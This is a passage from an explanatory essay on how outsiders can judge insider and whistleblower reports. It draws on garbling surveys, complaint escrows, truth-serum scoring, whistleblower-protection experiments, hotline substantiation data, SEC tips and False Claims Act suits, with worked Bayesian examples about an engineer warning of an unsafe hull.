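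They could not check whether the extra reports were true. In *Hard garbling methods for monitoring harassment at scale* (2025), Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues say they have replicated the main result twice, and describe a planned trial with 5,377 workers. The trial compares recording 20% of answers as "yes" with recording only 1%. It also includes questions about fatal accidents at the workers' own firms. The researchers can compare the answers with newspaper reports to see whether garbling produces false claims.

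Garbling works better for measuring how common a problem is than for judging one person. At a true rate of 5.7%, about 25 in every 100 workers would have a "yes" on record, but only about six would have answered "yes". Even if every worker answered truthfully, a recorded "yes" would have a likelihood ratio of at most 5, because the system records a "yes" for every victim and for a fifth of everyone else. That might be enough evidence to send a supervisor on a training course, but not to dismiss him.

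The method also needs a large workforce. If a legislator asked an independent body to survey 200 employees about skipped safety tests, the automatic answers alone could throw the estimate off by about 7 percentage points in either direction. Boudreau and colleagues reduced this error by fixing the number of automatic answers in advance. None of this helps with honest mistakes, since an engineer who misread a test will misreport it however safe she feels.

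### Holding a complaint until a second arrives

The first person to complain often takes the greatest risk. In *Information Escrows*, Ayres and Unkovic (2012) propose letting people leave a complaint with a trusted intermediary, who passes it on only if someone else complains about the same person. They focus mainly on sexual harassment but suggest that the system could also work for whistleblowers.

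Someone who uses such an escrow doesn't know whether anyone has complained before her, so she can't have copied an earlier complaint. If two engineers use it to describe the same skipped test, the legislator can treat their reports as much closer to independent than if the second engineer had read about the first one's report in a newspaper. Ayres and Unkovic point out that publicity can also lead honest people to reinterpret what happened to them, and an escrow avoids this too.

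In the earlier example, each of the five engineers has a 0.30 chance of reporting a dangerous hull and a 0.03 chance of reporting a safe one. If they complain directly, at least one will do so 83% of the time when the hull is dangerous and 14% of the time when it is safe. Learning that somebody has complained therefore raises the legislator's estimate of the probability that the hull is dangerous from 10% to 40%. An escrow that waits for two complaints would release them for 47% of dangerous hulls and 0.8% of safe ones. A release would raise her estimate to 86%, but she would hear nothing about more than half of the dangerous hulls.

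The escrow is supposed to make up for this by persuading more people to report. If it raised each engineer's chance of complaining to 0.50 when the hull is dangerous and 0.05 when it is safe, it would release complaints about 81% of dangerous hulls, almost as many as before, and a release would still raise the legislator's probability of danger to 80%. If it persuaded no one else to report, it would mostly delay or bury warnings. Ayres and Unkovic worry that people who would have complained openly may use the escrow instead and never find a match, so they would let anyone withdraw from it and complain directly. Two friends could also agree to file matching complaints, which would look independent when they weren't.

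For a dangerous product, an escrow that waits for a second complaint seems hard to justify. The legislator in the earlier example should order an inspection whenever the chance of danger is above 0.4%, and a single complaint easily raises it above that level. The case for an escrow is stronger when the only possible response is drastic, such as dismissing someone.

Callisto, an American non-profit organisation, has offered an escrow for survivors of sexual assault since 2015, initially on college campuses. Survivors enter details that identify the perpetrator. If two survivors identify the same person, a counsellor now contacts each to explain their options, so a match doesn't start a formal complaint by itself. In its early years Callisto said that survivors who visited its website were several times more likely to report an assault than those who didn't. This is weak evidence that the website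 increased reporting, because people already thinking about reporting are more likely to visit it.

Boudreau and colleagues doubt that escrows would have helped much in the Bangladeshi factories. Among teams with at least one victim of sexual harassment in their sample, they estimate that only 8% had a second victim. The figure was 14% for physical harassment and 17% for threats. However, they based these estimates on about seven workers per team, while teams averaged 53 members. If 7.7% of a 53-person team had experienced sexual harassment, the team would have about four victims, though not necessarily of the same harasser. Victims may therefore have been less isolated than the estimates suggest.

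### Scoring answers when nobody knows the truth

Some economists have tried to reward honesty without checking anything. Dražen Prelec proposed a method in 2004 that he called the Bayesian truth serum. Each person answers a question and also predicts how everyone else will answer. Her score has two parts:

score = ln(actual share giving her answer / average predicted share) + accuracy of her own prediction

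The average is geometric. The accuracy term is the sum, over all possible answers, of the actual share times ln(her predicted share / actual share). It is zero for a perfect prediction and negative otherwise.

Suppose 30% of a company's engineers say a hull is unsafe, but on average they predicted that only 15% would. Everyone who said "unsafe" scores ln(0.30 / 0.15), or about 0.69, on the first part, because that answer was twice as common as they had predicted. An engineer who predicted 15% loses about 0.07 for inaccuracy, while one who predicted 30% loses nothing.

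The method relies on people treating their own opinion as evidence about what others think. An engineer who believes the hull is unsafe will usually expect more people to share that view than her colleagues expect. She therefore thinks the average prediction is too low and that her honest answer will score best.

Peer prediction, which Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed in *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (2005), pays each person according to how well her report predicts somebody else's. Suppose two inspectors examine a hull that has an even chance of being unsafe. Each finds a crack 80% of the time if the hull is unsafe and 20% of the time if it is safe. If one inspector finds a crack, there is a 68% chance that her colleague does too, and if she finds none, the chance is 32%. The organiser uses each inspector's report to choose which of these two forecasts to make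 about her colleague's report, and pays her 1 minus the square of the forecast's error. If her colleague is honest, an inspector who has found a crack can expect to be paid 0.78 on average for reporting it and 0.65 for hiding it.

But if both inspectors agree to say "no crack" whatever they find, each gets 0.90, which is more than they earn by telling the truth. A manager could easily suggest such an agreement to them.

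These methods work even less well for insiders who know something their colleagues don't. An engineer who alone saw the test fail expects everyone else to call the hull safe, so peer prediction would pay her to say the same. If all the engineers learned the same faulty inspection method, they would be paid for agreeing even though their agreement isn't evidence of safety. Prelec's method also needs many respondents, because in a team of three a single answer changes the result by 33 percentage points. A points system is unlikely to sway somebody who expects to lose her career. These methods seem better suited to surveying a whole profession than to judging one warning.

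### Rewards, penalties and protection

When somebody can eventually check a report, the authorities can base their treatment of the insider on the result. This can deter liars, but it can also silence honest people who aren't sure. For example, an engineer who would value being proved right at $50,000 would find reporting worthwhile only if she were confident enough to risk being proved wrong.

| What happens to her | She reports if she is at least this sure |
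|---|---|
| A $100,000 fine if nobody confirms her report | 67% |
| The same fine, but only if investigators decide she lied | 17% |
| She loses a job worth $200,000 unless somebody confirms her report | 80% |
| The same, with a $150,000 reward if somebody does | 50% |

The second row uses an assumed 10% chance that investigators would mistake an honest error for a lie. Even if the chance of a fine were that low, someone who invented a story with a 1% chance of being confirmed would expect to gain $500 and lose about $9,900 in fines. Fining only people who knowingly lie therefore deters fabrication while letting an engineer who is 20% sure come forward. The European Union's directive likewise requires penalties only for people who knowingly report false information.

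Protecting insiders only when someone confirms their reports would silence an engineer who is 70% sure that a hull is dangerous. Confirmation may also depend on records that the company controls and could destroy. A reward encourages her to speak, but it only partly makes up for missing protection, as the table shows.

Chassang and Padró i Miquel doubt that authorities can fine-tune these payoffs in practice. Even the World Bank has to work through local courts, and a law against retaliation can't stop colleagues from shunning someone who reports. Authorities can usually control whether they inspect, so the two economists concentrate on that decision.

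### Sending somebody to look

An inspector whom both sides trust can check a claim that outsiders can't. If an engineer warns that a hull is unsafe, the inspector can read the company's test records in confidence and report only whether the hull passed. The engineer only has to say where to look, such as at the pressure test from March, without having to prove her claim or even be trustworthy. David Lochridge asked for a scan of the Titan's hull, which an outside inspector could have carried out whatever anyone thought of Lochridge's motives.

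An inspector can still expose the source by the way he investigates. If he asks only for the file the source mentioned, the company will work out who told him about it. He should ask for a range of files and inspect the company as part of a routine programme that also covers firms nobody has complained about.

Brazil has run a programme of this sort for local government, in which a federal agency audits municipalities chosen by public lottery and publishes its findings. It has carried out more than 2,241 audits, according to the Inter-American Development Bank. Auditors found 8% less corruption in municipalities that had been audited before, and legal action against corrupt politicians rose by 20%, according to IDP's *Do audits help fight corruption in Brazil?*. A lottery needs no complaint to start an audit, so an auditor's arrival does not expose an informant. But it makes no use of what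 insiders know. A regulator could keep the lottery and give more tickets to firms that have drawn complaints, which is close to the policy that Chassang and Padró i Miquel recommend.

Inspectors are less able to test a forecast or a claim about what managers knew. They also need to be independent of the company, which is hard to guarantee if the company chooses and pays them, and to arrive before anyone removes the evidence.

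## Experiments on how people make and judge such reports

Most of the reporting rates in the examples so far were invented, because real rates are hard to measure when nobody can count hidden wrongdoing. In a laboratory game, the experimenter knows who misbehaved and so can tell which reports are true.

### A game of employers, employees and prosecutors

Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider (2018), in *Whistleblower Protection*, ran such a game with 600 people, nearly all of them students at the University of Hamburg. Each session had 30 rounds. In every round a computer formed new groups of four, made up of an employer, an employee, a prosecutor and a bystander who made no decisions. A round had four steps:

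1. The employer chose whether to misbehave. Misbehaving earned her 50 points and cost the bystander 70, or 50 if the prosecutor caught her.
2. The employee said whether he would report her if she had misbehaved, and whether he would report her if she had not.
3. The prosecutor learned only whether there was a report, and chose whether to investigate. An investigation always revealed the truth, and a guilty employer paid a fine of 60 points.
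4. The employer chose whether to dismiss the employee, who would then lose his wage of 40 points.

In each round, a random half of the employees were less productive than the replacement an employer could hire, so dismissing them was profitable, while the other half were more productive. When the rules gave employees no protection, employers dismissed nearly all the less productive ones, whether or not they had reported anything. They dismissed only 1% of the more productive employees who kept quiet but 30% of those who reported, even though the employer lost 10 points each time.

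In the main protected version, an employer could not dismiss anyone who had made a report, true or false. In another version, an employee was protected only if the prosecutor investigated and confirmed the misbehaviour. The last two columns of this table are calculated from the reporting rates and the legislator's usual starting point of 10%.

| Employee | Protection | Reported real misbehaviour | Reported an innocent employer | Likelihood ratio | A 10% prior becomes |
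|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less productive | None | 76% | 23% | 3.3 | 27% |
| Less productive | After any report | 97% | 81% | 1.2 | 12% |
| Less productive | If confirmed | 92% | 19% | 4.8 | 35% |
| Productive | None | 64% | 14% | 4.6 | 34% |
| Productive | After any report | 89% | 38% | 2.3 | 21% |
| Productive | If confirmed | 80% | 5% | 16 | 64% |

When everyone who reported was protected, more of the real misbehaviour came to light, as supporters of such laws hope, but false reports rose by more. A report from a less productive employee became almost worthless as evidence, because he could save his job by accusing an innocent employer.

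Productive employees also made more false reports, which is harder to explain because employers almost never dismissed them for keeping quiet. Of the 44 people who played a productive employee with an innocent employer under this rule, 16 never made a false report and 10 always did. On average, the 10 were more risk-averse than the 16. They may have felt they had nothing to lose by making a false report to protect themselves against a very unlikely dismissal.

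The prosecutor could not see how productive the employee was, so he had to judge all reports alike. The share of reports that were true was 71% without protection and 58% with protection after any report. He gained 10 points for investigating if the employer had misbehaved and lost 20 if she had not, so investigating was worthwhile only when the chance of misbehaviour was above two thirds. Protection therefore moved the share of true reports from just above this threshold to below it, and prosecutors investigated 65% of reports, down from 93%.

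Many prosecutors still investigated when doing so was no longer profitable, apparently out of concern for the bystander. After the game, each player decided how to split some money with a stranger. Under the protected rule, prosecutors who gave away half were about 27 percentage points more likely to investigate a report than those who kept everything. Even so, trust declined during the session. The rate of false reports from less productive employees rose from 77% in the first ten rounds to 90% in the last ten, while the rate at which prosecutors investigated reports fell from 73% to 57%.

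Employers had little reason to behave better. Those with less productive employees misbehaved 38% of the time without protection and 39% with it. Those with productive employees misbehaved 42% of the time without it and 56% with it, though that difference could be due to chance.

Requiring confirmation removed the reward for lying. False reports fell sharply, true ones stayed common, and employers with less productive employees misbehaved only 20% of the time. But prosecutors investigated 79% of reports in this version, compared with 93% when nobody had protection. The published rates imply that about three quarters of these reports were true, a slightly higher share than without protection. The prosecutors seem to have trusted reports less because the reporters had protection, even though this kind of protection gave reporters no reason to lie.

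Mechtenberg and colleagues don't recommend the rule as a policy, since real investigations take time and make mistakes. They cite Heinisch, a German geriatric nurse who correctly reported misbehaviour by her employer. Several German courts upheld her dismissal before the European Court of Human Rights found in her favour. In another version of the game, investigations missed 30% of real misbehaviour. Employers misbehaved more often than when investigations were perfect, and employees reported slightly less of the misbehaviour, though the drop in reporting could again be chance.

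Mechtenberg and colleagues also tried two smaller changes to the rule that protected anyone who reported. One gave protection only if the report led to an investigation, whatever the investigation found. The other added a loss of 10 points for any employer under investigation, innocent or guilty. Neither change clearly reduced false reports, so the players don't seem to have cared much that a false report would hurt the employer.

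The students might have minded lying more outside a laboratory. A false report that saved a less productive employee's job cost the employer 40 points, as much as the employee's wage. But 40 points were worth less than €3, and only three of the 30 rounds counted towards anyone's pay. The instructions called misbehaviour "TRIANGLE" and described a report as asking the prosecutor to investigate, which may have made lying feel less serious than accusing a real manager of a crime. But a real employee who faces dismissal has far more to gain from protection than these students did. The game can't show what share of real insiders lie, or even whether that share is higher or lower than in the game.

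The game also leaves out most of what an outsider would use to tell true reports from false ones. Employees couldn't attach a test record or name a colleague who had seen the same thing, so all reports looked the same. Laws in countries such as the United States and Britain protect people who reasonably believe what they report, and the game treated every false report as meeting that standard. Every employee also knew for certain what the employer had done, so the game excluded sincere mistakes, such as an engineer misreading a pressure test.

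The direction of the effect is more believable than its size. If a report brings a benefit whether or not it is true, people who need that benefit will report more often when nothing is wrong. An outsider can look for this in a real case by comparing the date of the report with the date the insider first needed the benefit. An engineer who complained a week after a bad performance review, under a law that made complainants hard to dismiss, is closer to the less productive employees in the game than David Lochridge, whose inspection report on the Titan did not save his job.

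### Named and anonymous reports

An insider who can't rely on legal protection may protect herself by reporting anonymously. In a compilation of company hotline data from 2003 to 2006, 54% of reports were anonymous. The people who read such reports have to decide whether to take them as seriously as signed ones.

Hunton and Rose (2011), in *Effects of Anonymous Whistle‐Blowing and Perceived Reputation Threats on Investigations*, claimed to have tested how 83 experienced audit committee members, the directors who oversee a company's accounts, respond to whistle-blowing allegations. According to the paper, the directors found an allegation against senior executives less credible if it was anonymous, and assigned fewer resources to investigating it. The paper claimed the same effects for allegations that threatened the directors' own reputations.

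Those results are unreliable. The journal retracted the paper in 2015, according to Retraction Watch's *Former accounting prof adds his 32nd retraction* (2015). James Hunton had generated the data and did not provide supporting evidence when asked. His former employer, Bentley University, had already found compelling evidence that he fabricated data in two other studies without his co-authors' knowledge.

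Hunton's co-author Jacob Rose was in much the same position as an outsider judging an insider. Nobody had shown that the data in this study were false, but Rose had learned that Hunton had probably invented data elsewhere, and he could get no answer from Hunton about the data in this one. He told Retraction Watch that he asked the editors for retractions within a day or two of receiving the university's report. He used Hunton's record to judge a claim he couldn't check, as Goldman recommends. The retraction doesn't show that directors treat anonymous reports fairly, so a reader who changed her mind because of the paper should go back to what she thought before.

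In *The Effects of Reputation Threat and Whistle-Blowing Report Source*, Guthrie (2008) gave 47 heads of internal audit and 47 of their deputies a written case about fraudulent accounts, adapted from Hunton and Rose's materials. The participants had an average of 13 years' experience in internal audit. Hunton and Rose's data play no part in her main results, but they undermine a comparison she made between internal auditors and directors.

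The auditors found the allegation less credible when it was anonymous, but they assigned similar resources to investigating it. Their comments suggest that they deliberately set their doubts aside. This is sensible because even a heavily discounted report can easily justify an investigation. In the earlier example, an inspection was worth ordering if the chance of danger was above 0.4%. However, the auditors were responding to a hypothetical case and budget, and 94 people may be too few to reveal a modest difference.

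Guthrie also varied how the fraud had happened. In one version the culprit exploited serious weaknesses in controls that the company had previously evaluated, and in the other he bypassed the controls. The auditors found the first version less credible. That version would reflect worse on people in their position, and they said they felt more responsible for that fraud, but they didn't report a greater threat to their reputations.

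An auditor who earlier found a system sound may doubt a report that it had many flaws out of self-protection, or because the earlier evaluation gave them a reason to doubt it. An outsider can't easily tell which from the auditor's answer alone. If a company says it looked into an engineer's complaint and found nothing, the outsider should ask whether the investigator had earlier approved the design.

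There are also fair reasons to give an anonymous report less weight. The reader often can't ask how the writer knows, whether he worked near the product or whether two letters came from the same person. Someone who hides his name also risks less by lying. But an honest employee who fears dismissal has the same reason to hide his name, so anonymity is only weak evidence of whether the writer is honest. Records of how often anonymous reports prove correct are a better guide than anyone's impression of a made-up case.

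### Judging honesty from manner

Meeting the engineer in person may not help a legislator much in telling whether he is lying. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (2006), by Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo, combined the results of 206 papers and reports with more than 24,000 judges. The judges watched or listened to people and tried to tell lies from truths without special training or equipment. They were right 54% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

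Participants accepted 61% of true statements and 53% of lies. An impression of honesty therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.61 / 0.53, or about 1.15. If the legislator began with an 80% belief that the engineer was sincere, she should raise it only to 82% if he seemed honest and lower it only to 77% if he seemed to be lying. Elizabeth Fricker advises hearers to watch a speaker for signs of deceit, but most hearers do this badly.

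Bond and DePaulo also found that people who badly want to be believed tend to look deceptive. This is a particular problem for insiders. An engineer who has risked her career to warn of a danger probably wants badly to be believed, while a spokesman who has given the same denial many times may feel no strain. A legislator who trusts her instincts could favour the spokesman just because he looks calmer.

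People detect lies somewhat better when they ignore manner and focus on content. In *The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection* (2023), Bruno Verschuere and colleagues ran nine studies in which people judged written statements, transcripts, and recorded or live interviews. Participants who used their intuition did no better than chance at telling lies from truths, but those told to consider only how detailed each statement was did better than chance.

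This gives the legislator another reason to ask exactly which weld failed, where and when. But a confidentiality agreement may force an engineer to be vague, and a liar may supply details because he has heard that they are convincing. She also can't detect an honest mistake this way.

### Allowing for doubtful sources

Under both the Bovens–Hartmann and Olsson models, a hearer should trust a source less after a surprising claim, and people do this without being told to. In a second experiment by Collins and colleagues, 131 people rated a speaker's reliability from 0 to 10, then rated it again after learning what he had claimed. On average, ratings rose by 0.45 points after an expected claim and fell by 1.1 after an unexpected one.

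The drop is reasonable in itself, but it puts insiders at a disadvantage. An engineer who says a well-known product is dangerous usually surprises listeners, while the company's reassurance is what most of them expected. If listeners then use their lowered opinion of the engineer to discount the same warning again, they make the double-counting error described earlier.

People follow the models less closely in how far they change their minds. In an earlier version of the stock market experiment, described in *Partial source dependence and reliability revision*, Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch (2018) asked 100 people how likely a crash was. The average answer rose from 29% to 65% after three economists had each said they were completely certain of a crash.

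Under the Bovens–Hartmann model, the participants should have raised their estimates much more than they did. They rated economists as 64% reliable on average. If an unreliable economist is as likely as not to predict a crash, three independent predictions should raise the probability of a crash from 29% to about 97%. Even if unreliable economists predict a crash nine times in ten, the probability should rise above 90%.

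The participants were not necessarily wrong, because the model assumes that a reliable source makes no mistakes, and no economist can be certain of a crash six months ahead. They may also have suspected that economists copy each other. But other evidence suggests that people give too little weight to what others tell them. *Belief revision in a micro-social network* (2020) compared people's judgements with a Bayesian model's and found that people treated others' beliefs as much weaker evidence than their own experience. An outsider who has seen a product work many times may therefore underrate a warning from someone who has seen inside it.

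### Allowing for connected sources

In the same version of the stock market experiment, the average estimate of the chance of a crash fell from 65% to 32%, close to its starting level, when people learned that all three economists had gone to a school with a bad reputation. It fell only to 55% when the school had a good reputation. People evidently can allow for a shared background when an experimenter points it out and tells them how to interpret it.

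People may not notice on their own that several reports share one source. Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019), in *The Illusion of Consensus*, ran four experiments comparing conclusions based on several independent original sources with conclusions based on only one. Participants were equally confident in both. A legislator who made the same mistake would be as impressed by five newspaper articles quoting one engineer as by five articles each quoting a different engineer.

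The evidence that people mistake repetition for independent agreement is mixed. FORRT's *The Illusion of Consensus*, an entry in a database of repeated psychology experiments, records one failed attempt to reproduce the result. But *Social influence and informational independence* describes a study of 200 people, with hypotheses and analyses fixed in advance, in which participants also ignored whether sources depended on each other. The wording of the task seems to matter, since people do give independent agreement more weight than repetition when experimenters stress that the original sources worked separately.

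Seeing a news headline several times also makes people more inclined to believe it, and the effect is about the same whether one social media user shares it repeatedly or several users share it once each. Repetition can therefore persuade people even when it adds no witnesses. An accusation against an employer differs from a headline, but one that spreads online would reach a legislator in a similar way.

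In *Impact of sequential reports with different source dependencies*, Madsen, Connor Desai and Pilditch (2025) asked more than 400 people to imagine investigating a warehouse fire for an insurance company. An expert named Eric blamed arson. Participants could then choose to hear from Robert, who had read Eric's report, or Jimmy, who had not. Most preferred Jimmy, except when both men worked for different companies from Eric's and examined different evidence. In that case, more people thought the two reports would be equally useful.

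Everyone then read both reports. When the reports agreed with Eric's, participants became more confident of arson, but Jimmy's report did not raise their confidence more than Robert's. Jimmy also lost more of their trust by disagreeing with Eric than Robert did, although only Jimmy had formed his opinion independently. The experiment may have obscured the difference between the two, because participants read Robert's report first and then had to pretend they hadn't.

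If real investigators behave the same way, they will look for an independent witness and then forget to give his account extra weight. Before asking a second engineer about the hull, a legislator's staff could guard against this by asking whether he has seen or discussed the first engineer's complaint, and then writing down how much weight his agreement would deserve.

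## How often insider reports turn out to be right

Records of real reports cover far more people than any experiment, but they usually show what an investigator, regulator or court decided, which isn't always the truth.

### Company hotlines

The largest collection of insider reports comes from NAVEX, a company that sells hotlines and software for handling complaints. Its *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* covers 2.37 million reports that 4,052 organisations received in 2025. At the median organisation, investigators who reached a verdict found the allegation at least partly correct in 44% of cases.

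NAVEX has a commercial interest in these systems looking useful, and it treats a high substantiation rate as generally a good sign. The accused organisation, or somebody it pays, usually judges the allegations. A tenth of organisations substantiated 8% of allegations or fewer, and another tenth substantiated 83% or more. Some workforces are unlikely to be ten times as accurate as others, so the organisations probably receive different kinds of complaint or apply different standards of proof.

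The subject of the complaint matters a great deal, as these rates for all the reports pooled together show:

| Subject of report | Anonymous | Substantiated |
|---|---|---|
| Imminent threat to people, animals or property | 7% | 83% |
| Misuse of the organisation's assets | 21% | 74% |
| Data privacy | 8% | 74% |
| Product quality and safety | 18% | 69% |
| Accounting and auditing | 29% | 46% |
| Harassment | 41% | 45% |
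| Discrimination | 40% | 32% |
| Retaliation | 31% | 16% |

The product safety category probably includes many routine faults that anyone on the factory floor could confirm, like the loose glue that David Lochridge found on the Titan's ballast bag, so its 69% rate is weaker support for an engineer's warning about a hull than it looks. The rate was also only 46% in 2022, and the rate for accounting complaints fell from 61% to 46% in a single year. Employees can't have become so much better or worse at spotting problems in that time, so it is more likely that the mix of complaints changed, or the way organisations classified them.

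Retaliation claims may be substantiated less often because they depend on a manager's motive, which is hard to prove. The organisation may also be less willing to substantiate them, since it wants to catch an employee who steals from it but is itself the accused in a retaliation claim. Both explanations fit the pattern in the table, and NAVEX's figures can't distinguish between them. Even if an engineer can't prove that her boss punished her for warning about the hull, her warning may have been correct.

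### Why 44% is not a likelihood ratio

Unlike a likelihood ratio, a substantiation rate depends partly on how common the wrongdoing was in the first place. Even if the investigators never made a mistake, an outsider would need to know that to work out the ratio:

likelihood ratio = [s / (1 − s)] / [h / (1 − h)]

Here s is the share of reports that are true, and h is the prior probability of the wrongdoing. If s is 44% and h is 10%, the ratio is about 7. If h is 30%, the ratio falls to about 1.8, and if h is 44%, it is 1 and the reports provide no evidence. Nobody knows h for the organisations in NAVEX's database, because nobody has counted the wrongdoing that their employees didn't report.

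Investigators do make mistakes, of course. Suppose they uphold a share d of the true reports and a share f of the false ones. The share of reports that are really true is then:

true share = (substantiated share − f) / (d − f)

Two invented cases show that very different workforces can produce the same 44%. The last column shows what share of the reports that investigators rejected were true.

| Investigators uphold | True share of all reports | True share of rejected reports |
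|---|---|---|
| 80% of true reports and 10% of false ones | 49% | 17% |
| 50% of true reports and 5% of false ones | 87% | 77% |

The last column matters most to a legislator, because she hears mainly from people whose employers rejected their complaints. If complainants who are right and those who are wrong are equally likely to persist after a rejection, the people who reach her could be right 17% or 77% of the time, depending on how good the internal investigation was.

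The uncertainty is even greater for retaliation claims. If investigators were as accurate as those in the first row, a substantiation rate of 16% would mean that only 9% of the claims were true. If they upheld just 20% of true claims and 5% of false ones, the same rate would mean that 73% were true.

### Named and anonymous reports

At the median organisation in 2025, investigators substantiated 50% of reports from people who gave their names and 34% of anonymous ones. The gap has barely changed since 2023, when the rates were 50% and 33%.

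In odds, 50% is 1 to 1 and 34% is about 0.52 to 1, so the odds of a report holding up were roughly twice as high when it was named. Suppose an outsider took this at face value and halved the likelihood ratio for an anonymous report. The calm employee who raised the legislator's estimate from 10% to 53% would then raise it to about 36% if he hid his name. That is still far above the 0.4% at which an inspection was worth ordering. The auditors in Guthrie's experiment were therefore about right to investigate an anonymous allegation even though they doubted it.

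Discounting anonymous reports by even a factor of two may be too harsh. People report threats and privacy breaches mostly under their own names, and investigators uphold these complaints most often. People are much more likely to stay anonymous when they complain of discrimination or harassment, which are harder to prove. So part of the gap between how often named and anonymous reports are upheld probably reflects what people report anonymously rather than how truthful they are.

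Comparing reporting channels suggests that anonymity isn't the main reason reports are not upheld. At the median organisation, 71% of web reports were anonymous, compared with 50% of telephone hotline reports. Yet investigators upheld 39% of web reports and only 33% of telephone reports. They upheld 60% of reports made through other channels, which are generally made in person, and almost none of those were anonymous. Someone who complains face to face can answer questions on the spot and fetch documents the investigator didn't know to ask for.

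The gap may be wider than it looks, because NAVEX leaves out cases that organisations closed for insufficient information, and anonymous reports are probably more likely to end that way. At the median organisation, only 31% of anonymous reporters returned to the system to follow up. Suppose 30 of every 100 anonymous reports lack enough information to decide, compared with 10 of every 100 named ones. Investigators would then confirm 24 of the anonymous reports and 45 of the named ones, a gap of 21 percentage points instead of 16. Undecided reports could still be true, and an outsider who can pass questions to an anonymous source through a lawyer or a secure mailbox may be able to get enough information to decide some of them.

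### Tips to a regulator

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) received about 27,000 tips in fiscal year 2025 and awarded more than $60 million to 48 people, according to its *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). It would be a serious mistake to conclude from these figures that fewer than one tip in 500 was any good.

Two people sent about 12,000 of the tips, and the commission received about 15,000 from everyone else. The same two had sent more than 14,000 the year before. Judging whistleblowers in general by the average tip would therefore mean judging them largely by these two people.

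An award also requires more than being right. The tip has to be voluntary and original, and lead to a successful case with sanctions above $1 million. The commission refused awards to 275 people in 2025. Its listed reasons include information that its staff never used and tips that came after officials had asked about the matter. Falsehood isn't on the list, although a false tip would be unlikely to lead to a successful case. One whistleblower whose help saved the staff a lot of time got no payment because the commission hadn't collected any money by the final order.

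The commission's capacity also limits the share of tips that can lead to a case. It filed 348 enforcement actions in fiscal 2026, and 113 of those followed from earlier convictions or orders (SEC, 2026). If each of the other 235 had started with a separate tip, and tips from everyone except the two prolific tipsters had continued to arrive at 15,000 a year, fewer than 2% of those tips could have led to a case, even if all of them were true.

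Whistleblower awards rose to 65 in fiscal 2026, worth more than $158 million in total, according to *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026* (Smoak, 2026). The increase isn't evidence that tips became more accurate, because awards often come years after the tip and depend on how readily the commission grants them. The awards do show that some insiders gave regulators information good enough to build a case on, but not how many of the other tipsters were wrong.

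### Lawsuits on the government's behalf

The False Claims Act comes closer to testing whether insiders are right, because officials with the power to demand documents examine each allegation. A whistleblower files a suit on the government's behalf, and the Justice Department then decides whether to take it over ("intervene"). If it declines, the whistleblower can continue the suit alone.

The law firm Kramer Levin found in a 2021 analysis that the department declined to join about three quarters of the suits on which it made a decision. The government recovered nothing in 90% of the suits the department declined. It recovered money in about 90% of those the department joined, and defendants in those suits nearly always settled. Overall, defendants paid the government nothing in nearly three quarters of the suits.

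An outsider should become more confident in an insider's case when the department takes it over, because the department has seen evidence the outsider hasn't and has its own reputation to lose. But the 90% figures overstate how well the department picks out true allegations, because its decision also affects the result. Companies have a strong reason to settle when they face the federal government. A whistleblower who takes on a large company alone may run out of money, so some of the declined suits might have succeeded with the department's support.

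The department's willingness to intervene also changes over time. Kramer Levin found that the intervention rate rose from 28% in the first year of the first Trump administration to 41% in the last. Some of that increase may not be real, since the data covered only finished cases, and cases the government backs tend to finish sooner. Still, a whistleblower's chances can depend on when she files as well as on what she knows.

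A Justice Department official recently said that the suits it declines are not necessarily meritless, according to the National Law Review. The government can also ask a court to dismiss a suit, but even in a record year it won only 25 such dismissals. Whistleblowers filed 1,297 new suits in fiscal 2025, according to the Justice Department.

Money recovered is a misleading measure too. *Whistleblowers Had a Record Year in 2025*, from the TAF Coalition, a group that promotes whistleblower suits, puts the year's total at $5.34 billion, including $2.29 billion (43%) from cases the government had declined to join. But two judgments, against a Johnson & Johnson subsidiary and CVS Caremark, account for about $1.9 billion of that $2.29 billion, and both are under appeal. Without those two, the declined cases' share falls to about 12%.

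Some of the people who file suits are outsiders. TAF Coalition reports that the Justice Department attributes the growth in suits to "data miners", who use AI to search public records for signs of fraud. A legislator can't use a total that mixes the two groups to judge how reliable employees are.

Hotline callers are proved right more often than people who sue, at 44% versus a little over a quarter, but this doesn't show that they are more accurate, because they often have less to prove. An internal investigator may need only to agree that part of a complaint about a rude supervisor was fair, while a plaintiff has to establish that a company defrauded the government, or at least worry the company enough to make it pay.

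### Wrongdoing that nobody reports

All these records begin with a report, so they can't show how often insiders see something wrong and say nothing. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) starts instead with 216 alleged frauds at large American companies and identifies who exposed each one. Employees did so in 17% of cases, a larger share than either auditors or the SEC.

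*How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (2023), by the same three economists, estimates that only about a third of corporate fraud is normally detected. When the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002, its clients had to find new auditors, who examined the books they inherited closely. The economists compared how much fraud emerged at these companies and at others. Their estimate assumes that Andersen's clients were no more dishonest than other companies, which is debatable given how the firm ended.

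If, as these two results suggest, a third of frauds come to light and employees expose 17% of those, then employees expose roughly 6% of all frauds. So if a legislator thinks there is a 10% chance that a company is committing fraud, learning that no employee has exposed one should lower her estimate only to about 9.5%. The share of frauds that employees tried to report may be higher than 6%, because some may have complained without anyone listening.

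NAVEX's data give outsiders a rough idea of how many complaints to expect. The median organisation received 1.65 reports for every 100 employees in 2025, or between 16 and 17 for a workforce of a thousand. Product safety made up 0.7% of all reports, so a typical company of that size would get about one product-safety complaint every nine years, and three in one year would stand out. But a tenth of organisations received more than 13.6 reports per 100 employees and another tenth fewer than 0.3, and a manufacturer will get more complaints about products than a bank will.

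Comparing the number of reports at different companies can even lead an outsider to the wrong conclusion. Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, analysed internal reports from American public companies, using data from NAVEX. Companies whose employees used the hotline more went on to have fewer lawsuits and smaller government fines. Perhaps the reports let managers fix problems early, or perhaps well-run companies make their staff feel safe to complain. Either way, frequent reports aren't a sign of a bad company, and a silent hotline may be more worrying. An outsider learns more from a sudden rise at one company than from a high total.

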